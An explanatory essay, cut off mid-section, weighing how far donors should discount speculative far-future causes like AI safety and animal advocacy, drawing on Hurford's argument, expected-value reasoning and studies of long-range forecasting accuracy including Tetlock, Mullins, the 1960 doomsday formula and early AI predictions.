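# Speculative arguments about the far future: how far to discount them in AI safety and animal advocacy

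## What is the argument for discounting speculative causes?

A cause area is a broad problem to which people give money and time, such as global health, farmed animal welfare, or AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out through evidence and reasoning how to help others most, people have argued for more than a decade about how to choose among causes. Some causes are supported by trials, while others rest on arguments and estimates, often about events far in the future. Critics argue that confident predictions about the future have a poor record, and that donors should therefore discount speculative causes. They usually have AI safety in mind, but animal advocates also make claims about distant generations, and it is not obvious why the objection should apply only to AI safety.

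Discounting here means giving less weight to a claimed benefit because the claim is uncertain, not because later lives matter less. A donor can believe that a child's pain in 2300 matters exactly as much as a child's pain today and still doubt that a donation now will prevent it.

Donors in this tradition usually compare causes by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives is worth 5 lives. The far future (here, anything from about a century ahead onward) counts for a lot in these sums because so many people might live in it. In *The moral value of the far future* (2014), the charity evaluator GiveWell described a popular idea in the movement, that most of the people whom giving can help have not been born yet. Longtermism is the stronger view that effects on the very long-run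 future mainly determine what we ought to do. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its best-known defenders, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he felt very confident only of a weaker claim, that the long-term future should be one priority among several.

Much longtermist work aims to reduce existential risks. *The Long-Term Future*, an introduction on the movement's website, defines these as events that could drastically and irreversibly curtail humanity's potential, with extinction as the clearest example.

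A simple calculation shows why such work looks attractive on paper. Suppose that a civilisation which survives this century has a 1% chance of lasting another billion years, with 10 billion people in each century. A billion years is 10 million centuries, so 10^17 people would live in that time, or 10^15 in expectation given the 1% chance. A donor with $10,000 could save four lives through a charity that hands out malaria nets and saves a life for every $2,500. The same money spent on research to prevent extinction might raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by, say, one in ten billion. Multiplied by 10^15 people, that increase is worth 100,000 lives in expectation, 25,000 times as many as the nets would save.

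The one-in-ten-billion figure is made up, yet it determines the result of the comparison. The figures for the size of the future are not much better supported. *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, a critical essay, quotes them from the longtermist literature and objects that anyone can change such assumptions at will, which makes the conclusion impossible to refute.

### Hurford's essay

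Hurford (2013) made the case for a discount in *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*. He agreed that the far future is by a wide margin the most important thing to consider and that people can influence it, but he denied that anyone knows how to influence it reliably. In discussion, he defined a speculative cause as one whose impact nobody has demonstrated with empirical evidence of sufficient quality, though the evidence need not be a randomised trial.

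Reduced to its premises, his reasoning runs like this:

1. Common-sense estimates of how much good a project does have failed where people checked them.
2. Predictions about the far future get no feedback, and experts judge badly without it.
3. Several biases favour large claims, and where feedback is missing nothing corrects them.
4. It is unwise to pay for a gamble when nobody can state the odds.

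So donors should fund proven work, or else work that teaches them something.

Hurford used "common sense" to mean arguments of the form "this ought to help". One such argument is that exchange programmes between the United States and China should create goodwill, which should make nuclear war less likely, so they should be an excellent use of money. He put the case for speeding up economic growth in the same group, along with the case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe AI.

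Hurford contrasted this with cases that someone had investigated. A quiz by Benjamin Todd asks readers to guess which of eight social programmes worked, and Hurford reported that people very rarely do well on it. The Even Start Family Literacy Program, which taught parents and children together, sounds likely to work, but it had no effect. Many people repeated the claim that the Fred Hollows Foundation could cure blindness for $50, but GiveWell found that figure suspect. GiveWell had once ranked VillageReach as its top charity, at under $1,000 per life saved, but after several revisions it was no longer sure that the charity had any impact.

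The deworming case is the most instructive because we know the size of the error. A published estimate put the cost of treating children for intestinal worms at $3.41 for each year of healthy life gained. GiveWell checked the spreadsheets behind the figure and found five errors. The corrected cost was $326.43, about 96 times as high.

One early reader reasonably asked whether the programmes in the quiz were a random sample or were chosen for being surprising. GiveWell's cases have a similar bias, because charities with spectacular numbers attract investigators, and those numbers are the most likely to contain mistakes. This weakens the cases as evidence about charity in general. I don't think it helps the case for speculative causes much, since they also attract attention through spectacular numbers.

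An error as large as the deworming one would not change the ranking. Dividing the 100,000 lives in the calculation above by 96 leaves about 1,040, still far more than four. Hurford knew of this reply, and answered that the rating agency Moody's had trusted in the same kind of safety margin before the financial crisis. His argument therefore works only if the errors are much larger than those in the charity cases, or if there is some reason to discount speculative causes other than the size of the errors.

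The premise about feedback is meant to show that estimates for speculative causes have larger errors. Hurford drew on psychological work by James Shanteau, and by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, on when to trust experts. Experts do well with stable subject matter, objective analysis and regular feedback, and badly with changing situations and human behaviour. Existential risk clearly falls into the second category. Some people hoped to avoid the problem by aiming at broad improvements, such as better education or research norms, which should help whatever the future brings. Hurford replied that a donor still has to fund a particular organisation doing a particular thing, and the effects of that are also uncertain.

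Hurford's premise about bias is weaker. He listed optimism, an inflated sense of control, the appeal of impressive claims (the "wow factor"), a tendency to overrate plans with many steps, and the fact that people forget most failed attempts to shape the future. He also granted that other biases work against speculative causes, including dislike of ambiguity and insensitivity to large numbers. He expected the first group to outweigh the second but did not show that it does. Readers objected that the "wow factor" was not an established bias in the psychological literature, and that the world was spending very little on existential risk, which is odd if people overrate it. Hurford narrowed his point to status within the movement.

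He thought there were few good opportunities to fund work that teaches something. Many promising organisations did not measure themselves well enough for a donor to learn from them, and others already had the money they needed. If he found no such opportunity, he would give to GiveWell's top charities. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell, published a milder version of this advice, saying that even someone fully convinced of the far future's importance has good reason to consider shorter-term, more certain ways of doing good.

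The argument applied to animal advocacy as well as AI from the start. When Hurford first named causes with high uncertainty, his examples were reducing existential risk and reducing the suffering of nonhuman animals. He himself advocated vegetarianism, and one reader who liked his essay on speculative causes but disliked his essay against eating meat wondered whether the difference lay in the essays or in himself. Hurford thought animal advocacy would no longer be too speculative if a few independent studies with control groups confirmed that it converts around 2% of the people it reaches. Such studies would establish an effect on present diets, but any effect on later centuries would remain as speculative as before.

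### Early objections and a change of mind

The most damaging objection in the comments started from Hurford's concession that the far future matters most. If it does, it is unclear why a malaria charity counts as the safe choice, since nobody knows how bed nets will affect the year 3000 either. Hurford accepted this, saying that the nets had a proven near-term effect but a speculative long-term one. A critic compared him to a shopper who buys the first television he sees because he can at least see it. Hurford answered that the other shop set its prices at random. His reply explains his discomfort, but it does not show that the random prices are worse on average, which he would need to show to persuade someone who shares his view of the far future.

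Others objected that Hurford's standard would have ruled out some of the best things people have ever done, such as Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine, which was almost entirely unproven because it was the first vaccine. Hurford regretted writing about what is "unproven" and said he had meant to favour work with tight feedback loops and an experimental approach.

A researcher at MIRI later argued that Hurford had picked the wrong comparison, because people are bad at engineering social change but rather good at mathematics. For example, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church laid foundations for computing, Claude Shannon for information theory, and Andrey Kolmogorov for probability. Mathematical work also provides feedback, because a proof either goes through or fails. This is a good answer to the charge that MIRI could not tell whether it was making progress. But donors are paying for safety, and the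 argument doesn't show whether progress on those theorems would make any actual AI system safer.

Hurford, who now goes by the name Peter Wildeford, has since changed his position considerably. By July 2023 he was co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities, which researches both animals and AI. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, Wildeford (2023) said he was focusing on AI risk because he saw it as a large and urgent threat, more pressing for the time being than animal welfare. He gave $1,000 each to four organisations he recommended, three working on AI policy and one, The Humane League, on farmed animals. He also gave probabilities for the state of the world in 2100, including 73% that it looks broadly as it does now and 9% that a rogue AI controls it, but warned that forecasting more than 75 years ahead is very hard. By April 2026, when he appeared on the Future of Life Institute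 podcast, he was head of policy at the AI Policy Network.

It is less clear why he changed his position. A reader asked him in a comment on the old essay in October 2024, but no one has replied. His use of the word "urgent" suggests that he may still hold the premises about the far future but no longer consider AI risk a far-future problem.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, changed his mind in a similar way and did give reasons. In *Three key issues I've changed my mind about*, written for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) said he had once regarded worry about advanced AI as a strange preoccupation but had come to see it as a case where the movement spotted an important issue early. He also credited his reading in the history of philanthropy, where he had found many cases of donors who showed remarkable foresight mainly by reasoning. He thought there were enough of these cases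 to be persuasive even allowing for history's tendency to remember successes. This directly contradicts Hurford's point about forgotten failures, though it is an impression from reading rather than a count.

### Predicting events and predicting differences

Two kinds of prediction run together in this dispute. A forecast of an event gives the probability that something will happen. A counterfactual forecast gives the difference that an action makes, which is the probability of the outcome if someone acts minus its probability if nobody does:

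P(outcome if we act) − P(outcome if we do not act)

Calculating the expected value of a gift requires an estimate of how much the gift changes the probability of an outcome. Suppose a forecaster correctly puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. A research grant might lower it to 9.999%, or raise it to 10.001% if the research happens to speed up dangerous systems. The forecaster's record would look equally good in both cases, although the donor would have done good in the first and harm in the second.

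Attempts to prevent a disaster can make it more likely. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* gives the example of virologists who engineer more dangerous viruses to prepare for them, creating something that could escape or be used maliciously. Someone who correctly predicts a pandemic could still help cause it by funding such research. *Quotes*, a forum post that collects recent remarks on backfire effects in AI safety, raises doubt about whether anyone can weigh these effects against the benefits precisely enough to call a project good or bad in expectation without an arbitrary judgement.

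Forecasts of events and forecasts of the difference an action will make also need different tests. To check forecasts of events, a researcher can take all the events to which a person gave a 10% chance and count how many happened. Checking a claimed difference requires a comparison group that did not get the treatment, and no such group exists for effects on the whole world. The social programmes and charities Hurford cites failed to make the difference people expected, even over a short period. Wildeford's later successes were in forecasting events. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, judged Wildeford's predictions at the end of 2024 for AI in 2025 very accurate. That is a reason to trust him about where AI is going, but much less of a reason to trust anyone's estimate of what a grant will do about it. When someone asked in 2023 how much funding Rethink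 Priorities had influenced, Wildeford had no number to give. The organisation's advice was only one influence on any grant, it sometimes made a grant less likely, and some of its research changed no decision.

Wildeford has drawn a related distinction about whether artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) will be good for animals if it is good for humans. On the causal reading, whatever makes the technology go well for humans also makes it go well for animals. He doubts this because AI systems might simply copy the human values of the 2020s. On the evidential reading, the question is only what probably happens to animals in a world where things have gone well for humans. He is more hopeful about this, because rapid growth and new technology would probably make factory farming obsolete. A donor who wants to help animals by funding AI safety needs the causal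 reading to be true.

### The argument in standard form

With that distinction built in, and with Hurford's unstated steps written out, the argument has four empirical premises and two about how to decide.

1. *Empirical.* Where people have checked confident estimates of the difference a project makes, the estimates have often been far too high.
2. *Empirical.* Nobody can check estimates of far-future differences in this way, and people judge worse without feedback.
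3. *Empirical.* In the absence of feedback, the biases that inflate such estimates outweigh those that deflate them.
4. *Empirical.* The claimed advantage of speculative causes over proven ones rests mainly on estimates of far-future differences.
5. *How to decide.* A donor should reduce the weight of an untested estimate in line with the record of the method that produced it.
6. *How to decide.* If nobody can say how large that reduction should be, a donor should prefer a well-measured benefit, unless the speculative gift buys useful information.

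*Conclusion.* Donors should prefer proven work, or work that teaches them something, to speculative causes.

Someone who ranks gifts by corrected expected value alone can accept the first five premises and reject the sixth. Their choice then depends on how large the correction is. The fourth premise has to be argued separately for each cause. None of the six premises is specific to AI. They apply to an animal charity only to the extent that its case rests on distant generations of animals rather than on measured benefits to hens alive now.

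## How accurate have confident long-range predictions been?

Hurford's argument depends on people being bad at judging the distant future. Critics of forecasting tend to support that claim with a famous blunder, and defenders answer with a famous success, but neither settles the question. This section still examines one blunder before the statistics, because the forecasters published their formula and anyone can see where it went wrong.

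### The end of the world on a Friday

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

Ordinary exponential growth never does this. A population that grows by the same percentage every year takes the same time over each doubling, and however large it gets, it is always finite. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed instead that the percentage itself goes up as the population does. People can communicate, so they can cooperate against nature, and more people make a stronger team. If the growth rate rises roughly in proportion to the number of people, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a limited stretch of time. With the constants that best matched the historical estimates,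 the population N in year t is

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula nearly equals 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The date has a stated margin of 5.5 years either way, and the curve typically missed the historical estimates by about 7%. The curve's values for later years are shown below, next to rounded United Nations estimates of the actual population.

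| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 8% too low |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.3 | 5% too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.15 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 3.4 times too high |

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, gave a formula that predicted the world's population would become infinite on that date. For thirty years its predictions were too low. In 1990 the error was still small, and someone who checked might reasonably have thought the formula was sound. Within another generation its predictions were far too high. On the date in the title, the world's population was about 8.3 billion.

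The formula's error shows up in the growth rates before it shows up in the totals. The formula predicted growth of 14% a year by 2020, which would require well over half of all women of childbearing age to give birth every year. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and had dropped to about 1% by 2020. *End of the world in 2026*, an online article that plots the formula against newer data, attributes the error to the lack of any limit on resources. That seems wrong, or at least not the main reason, because food supply per person rose over the period. The formula had no term for how many children people want. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two now, as fewer children died, girls stayed in school longer, contraception spread, and couples chose smaller families.

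The formula's close fit to past population estimates was much weaker evidence than it looked. It had three adjustable constants, and many curves can match a series that mostly rises slowly. *End of the world in 2026* reports that a doomsday around 2100, with a slightly larger exponent, also gives a reasonable fit. The margin of 5.5 years covered only how far the scatter in the old estimates could shift the date if the formula was right, and left out the chance that the formula would stop applying. Von Foerster and colleagues reassured readers that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. That was true in calendar years, but the formula gave nearly ten times the 1958 population by 2020 and an infinite population six years later.

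Von Foerster and his colleagues did not mean the date very seriously. Their paper's subtitle made it conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. They also ran the formula backwards, which put the first human 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe. They mentioned space travel as one remedy for overcrowding, provided that nobody got a permit to come back. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and was using the prediction to get attention for birth control.

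This makes the paper hard to score. It failed about as badly as a prediction can if it is read as a plain prediction, but if it is read as conditional on growth continuing as before, it was never tested, because growth did not. In a sober forecast that hardly anyone quotes, the authors also expected food technology to keep pace with population for at least three more generations, and so far it has.

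### Experts on world politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made the best-known attempt to replace such anecdotes with counts. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), and published the results in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The typical question offered three outcomes. For example, an expert might have to divide ten points among the possibilities that a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election, according to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*.

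The average expert in Tetlock's book did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicts more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. People usually remember the book for the joke that experts did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. One group of experts did worse than chance, while another beat it and sometimes beat the simple rule too. Collins's *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* reports the economist Bryan Caplan's complaint that the format made random guessing look too good. Tetlock asked hard questions and fixed the possible answers in advance, so a random guess could never be as absurd as growth of a million per cent. That is a fair point about the comparison with chance, but the average expert still did worse than the simple rule.

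Tetlock's book provides little evidence about far-future predictions, because by "long-term" he mostly meant three to five years. He also asked some people about longer periods, but their answers could not be checked until later.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The last of these came due in 2022. The forecasters gave the probability that each of various countries would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change or regions break away. Tetlock and colleagues counted forecasters as specialists if the subject was a large part of their professional work.

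The study used the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, which is very poor for rare events, and the study included two harder benchmarks. One always predicts no change. The other always gives the frequency with which such changes turned out to happen, which nobody could have known beforehand. The average scores at 25 years were as follows.

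| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Rule using the true frequency | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Rule predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The forecasters did well. When a country did acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years, nuclear specialists had given that outcome an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from other forecasters. When a country did not, the specialists had given it an average of 9% and the others 13%. On questions about borders, specialists were no more accurate than other forecasters.

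This bears on Hurford's premise that experts judge badly where they get no feedback. Specialists in nuclear proliferation get very little, since countries hardly ever build a bomb, but they still predicted well 25 years ahead. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, takes up the political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion that expertise should help where causes are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone. Building a bomb requires certain materials, skills and motives, and a specialist can check who has them, but borders change in too many different ways for a similar check.

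The study is limited evidence because only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) declared nuclear weapons in the whole period, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could attribute the results to easy questions in a quiet period of history. The specialists also gave Iran a 52% chance on average, slightly more than the other forecasters did, but Iran never declared a weapon. The specialists' lead remained when the researchers rescored the answers as if it had.

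Confident forecasts did worse than the averages suggest. When specialists put the chance of a nuclear declaration above 50%, it failed to happen 23% of the time. For other forecasters the figure was 45%, close to a coin toss. Most people who started with a five-year risk of 10% or more also raised it too little for longer periods, at least if the risk was steady. If an event has the same probability f in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 1% annual risk of nuclear war comes to 63% over a century, and a 10% risk in five years comes to 41% over twenty-five.

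The 1997 group also gave probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. For the first ten years, specialists gave 5% and the others 13%, and the specialists scored better because nobody used one. For the full century, the two groups gave almost the same probability, 40% and 42%, but nobody can score those forecasts until 2097.

Tetlock and colleagues estimated accuracy over longer periods by fitting a curve to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extending it. On this curve, forecasts about borders become no better than always answering 50% soon after fifty years, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts still beat that standard after a hundred. This is an interesting guess, but it relies on only three horizons and extends the curve to four times the longest of them. Extrapolating a smooth curve can fail, as it did in the 1960 paper.

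### Old forecasts of technology and society

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) studied what makes technology forecasts accurate, in a project that covered 300 of them. Of nine attributes, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen at all, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Predicted events happened later than forecast about as often as they happened earlier, which is some evidence against the idea that forecasters always promise things too soon.

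Open Philanthropy then paid for a follow-up limited to forecasts made ten or more years ahead, because it wanted to know how far to trust such forecasts when making grants. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 769 forecasts from 16 documents that the foundation chose, including the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*, United Nations projections and NASA studies. Her team could check 435 of them, and 152 of those (35%) came true on time. The rate varied by subject, from 18% for the economy to 41% for population, with technology at 37%.

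Forecasts seemed to be about as accurate at long range as at short range. The success rate was 34% for forecasts of ten years, 33% for eleven to twenty years and 36% for longer forecasts. The scoring rule probably explains much of this similarity. Unless the forecaster had given a range of dates, Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A ten-year forecast for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, while a thirty-year forecast for 2000 succeeded if it happened between 1991 and 2009. Thirty-year forecasts could therefore match the success rate of ten-year forecasts with errors three times as large.

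Her comparison of methods has a similar weakness. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, and forecasts by panels of experts only 16%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study, so the 16% may reflect that study more than expert forecasting in general. Some of the study's predictions were strange. One was that the army would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although soldiers had carried the bazooka since 1942.

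Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy researcher who commissioned the Mullins study, was disappointed and advised against drawing any major conclusion from its figures in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019). Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when some event would first occur, which suits "a vaccine will exist by 2000" but gives odd results for other kinds of forecast. He also found her comparison with random guessing unconvincing. After reviewing the whole field, he concluded that we can learn surprisingly little from past forecasting exercises. Many forecasts are too vague to score. For example, the RAND panel predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear what would count. Others are precise, but the statistics needed to check them no longer exist. Hardly any come with a baseline that would show how difficult they were,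 and the forecasters often had no reason to think that anyone would check their accuracy.

His most important complaint for judging confidence is that past forecasters almost never wrote down how sure they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence and badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. A 35% success rate therefore doesn't prove overconfidence, though it is a good reason not to treat such forecasts as a description of what will happen.

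Muehlhauser also re-examined the claim that expert accuracy falls to chance after about five years. Tetlock had written in a later book that accuracy declined "toward chance" over that period. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found the decline smaller than he had assumed.

Stated ranges are easier to test, and one test of them gave better results. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used statistical models to forecast up to 50 years ahead from data up to a past date, then compared the forecasts with what happened. For growth in income per head, inflation and growth in labour productivity, several of the models produced ranges that were meant to contain the true value 68% of the time and did so about 68% of the time in the typical country. Nobody made these forecasts at the time, and the models were fitted to long runs of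 data, which don't exist for an unprecedented event. Still, the results show that the range given for a 50-year forecast can accurately reflect its uncertainty, which the margin on the 1960 doomsday prediction did not.

### Two gradings of the futurists

The arguments for AI safety and for abolishing animal farming are more like futurists' predictions than like inflation forecasts. Two people have tried to grade many futurists at once, and they formed opposite impressions of their accuracy.

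Holden Karnofsky wanted to study forecasters he couldn't be accused of picking for their successes. He chose the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and used only their non-fiction. Arb Research, a small firm, spent about eight weeks searching 475 files, roughly a third of the three writers' published non-fiction, and rating each prediction for truth and difficulty. The difficulty scale ran from things everyone already knew to things no existing trend pointed to. Karnofsky then looked at the predictions that reached at least 30 years ahead. Arb judged the three neither great nor terrible (Leech 2022, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*), and Karnofsky called their record fine.

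The blogger Dan Luu assessed the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He couldn't judge many of them because their predictions were too vague or were about dates still to come, and everyone he could judge had a poor record. For comparison, he added several people he remembered as having been right, including the software engineer Steve Yegge.

| Predictor | Grader | Judged correct |
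|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | Leech | about 50% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | Leech | about 50% |
| Robert Heinlein | Leech | about 35% |
| Steve Yegge | Luu | 50% |
| Patrick Dixon | Luu | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Luu | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | Luu | 3% |

Some of the gap comes from who is on the list. Asimov earned his living from stories, so a dull but correct remark about 2014 did not hurt his career. Kurzweil and Kaku became known for striking visions of the future, and people with cautious visions rarely become famous futurists. Luu found that the worst predictors applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential progress or the importance of quantum mechanics, to every subject and knew little about those subjects. The better ones knew their field closely and learned from their mistakes. This agrees with what Tetlock found about his two groups of experts. Luu's evidence is weaker than it seems,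 though, because, as he acknowledges, he chose the good predictors from memory, knowing that they had done well.

Differences in difficulty also explain some of the variation in scores. The highest score in Luu's collection is 100%, held by the economist Bryan Caplan, who bet against other people's wild claims. Few people would say he was twice as good at foreseeing the future as Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that people would use the screens of their telephones to study documents and read passages from books. Heinlein got credit for the easy prediction that nobody would travel through time. Difficulty ratings are meant to correct for this, but they are also judgements. After Karnofsky had drafted his essay, the graders lowered the difficulty rating of one of Clarke's predictions. Karnofsky disagreed because he found the prediction impressive.

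People who grade long-range predictions disagree most about what counts as correct. Kurzweil is the clearest example because several people have graded his predictions. He claims that 86% of them came true. An admirer counted 115 correct out of 147, plus 12 that were "essentially correct" and off by only a year or two. Luu checked the Wikipedia list cited in support of the 86% figure and found that 7% were correct. Karnofsky, relying on two other assessments, rated Kurzweil's record somewhere between mediocre and fine. Lateness can't account for much of this disagreement, since Kurzweil's own figure would still be 78% without the 12 near misses, so the graders must disagree about whether the things he predicted have happened at all.

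A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend on which predictions are checked. Heinlein correctly expected that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold in 2000, but elsewhere he predicted that medicine would have conquered the cold, cancer and tooth decay. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, a celebrated 1967 work of futurism, and judged 12 correct. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future*, reviewed the book's list of a hundred likely inventions and judged fewer than half good and timely overall, but about 80% of those in computing and communications.

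The verdicts "fine" and "poor" differ partly because Karnofsky and Luu applied different standards. Karnofsky concedes that he has no benchmark and is only asking whether the three writers did as well as one would expect of a thoughtful person who wasn't trying very hard. Luu was stricter because he wanted to know which methods of prediction deserve trust, and for that purpose Kurzweil's record is a clear warning. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual rise at 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil had rounded up the rate of a slowing trend and then predicted that it would accelerate. This is much the same mistake as in the doomsday formula, though Kurzweil meant his forecast seriously.

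Neither grading produces a discount large enough for Hurford's purpose. Suppose a donor thinks the argument for preventing extinction is only as reliable as one of Kaku's predictions, with a 3% chance of being right. The 100,000 lives in the previous section's calculation then become 3,000, compared with four for the malaria nets. Karnofsky reasoned similarly when he said that even a Heinlein-like record would be enough to take big claims about AI seriously. But this calculation holds only if a donor who is wrong merely wastes the money. If acting on a false picture of the future can also do harm, a low hit rate justifies a much larger discount.

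### Where the record stops

Almost all the predictions that have been scored looked only a few decades ahead. Tetlock's oldest resolved forecasts cover 25 years. Mullins's documents date from 1964 to 2000, and most looked no further than 2000. Asimov's predictions for 2014 and the longest tests of economic models cover 50 years. The far future begins at about a century. The political scientist Paul Poast, commenting on the 25-year study in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, called even 25 years medium-term. Claims about the year 2500 are outside the record. Accuracy is arguably lower there, since it falls with distance in most studies that measure it properly, but nobody has data on how much lower. A few things may even be easier to predict over long periods than over short ones. Treisman's example is the tendency of economic development to make countries more democratic,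 which shows up over decades but not from year to year.

None of these collections set out to test forecasts about AI or about the end of meat-eating, which have separate and shorter records.

A donor also needs to know what difference an action will make, and the record contains almost no evidence on how well people predict this. Mullins's marking rules excluded forecasts of the form "this will cause that". Tetlock's forecasters predicted whether Iran would get nuclear weapons, but not how sanctions would change the odds. Poast raised this as an objection, and Tetlock and colleagues largely agreed. A policymaker might be mildly interested to hear that Iran has a 30% chance of going nuclear, but would much rather know how much lifting sanctions or threatening an attack would change that chance.

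John Maynard Keynes warned in 1919 that the peace terms imposed on Germany would lead to disaster, and people still admire the forecast. But many of those who agreed with him about the treaty may later have supported appeasing Hitler, and being right about the danger would not have been enough for them to know what to do in 1938.

Von Foerster and colleagues also thought that only a deliberate control mechanism, which they named a "peoplo-stat", could bring the birth rate down to the death rate, and that setting one up would be extraordinarily difficult. Unusually, this claim can be checked by comparing countries that adopted different policies. China limited family size by law, but Brazil's birth rate fell from about six children per woman to fewer than two without such a law.

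## How have predictions about AI fared?

People have been forecasting AI progress since the 1950s. Critics of AI safety usually cite the early forecasts, in which leading researchers wrongly expected human-level machines within a generation. In the 2020s, most forecasters have instead underestimated progress, including people with excellent records on other subjects.

### The first promises

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would fool its questioners about 30% of the time in a short typed conversation. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, thought a small group could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language in one summer. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating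 AI would be mostly solved within a generation. In 1985, Simon's deadline, computers could not hold a simple conversation.

The predictions people remember may not be typical. In a 1973 survey by Donald Michie, experts most often answered that adult human-level intelligence in computers was more than 50 years away. MIRI considers this sample more representative than those of other early surveys and thinks the experts did pretty well.

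*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Predictions fifty years apart were common. Armstrong and Sotala tested two jokes about the field. They found little support for the joke that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They found more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away, since 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing.

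Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers, explains that the column they had read as marking experts marked predictions that relied on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and at least four other people were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong counted the predictions again by the forecaster's field. Researchers working specifically on human-level AI predicted it would arrive in 10 to 25 years in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The difference looks more like the result of enthusiasts choosing the subject than of a habit common to all forecasters, though the numbers in each group are tiny.

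The match with failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed, so a 1970 forecast of AI in 2050 could not have been among the failures. Neither problem affects the evidence from forecasters' disagreement, since two dates fifty years apart can't both be close to correct. Armstrong and Sotala recommended much wider ranges around any predicted date for AI, but they did not recommend later dates.

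### Overconfident pessimism

Many people responded to the failed promises by assuming that AI must be very far off. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, objected in *Overconfident Pessimism*. He had noticed that scientists would agree with him that the future is very hard to predict, then say confidently that some difficult technology was more than 50 years away. If the future is that hard to predict, they could not rule out the technology arriving within 50 years.

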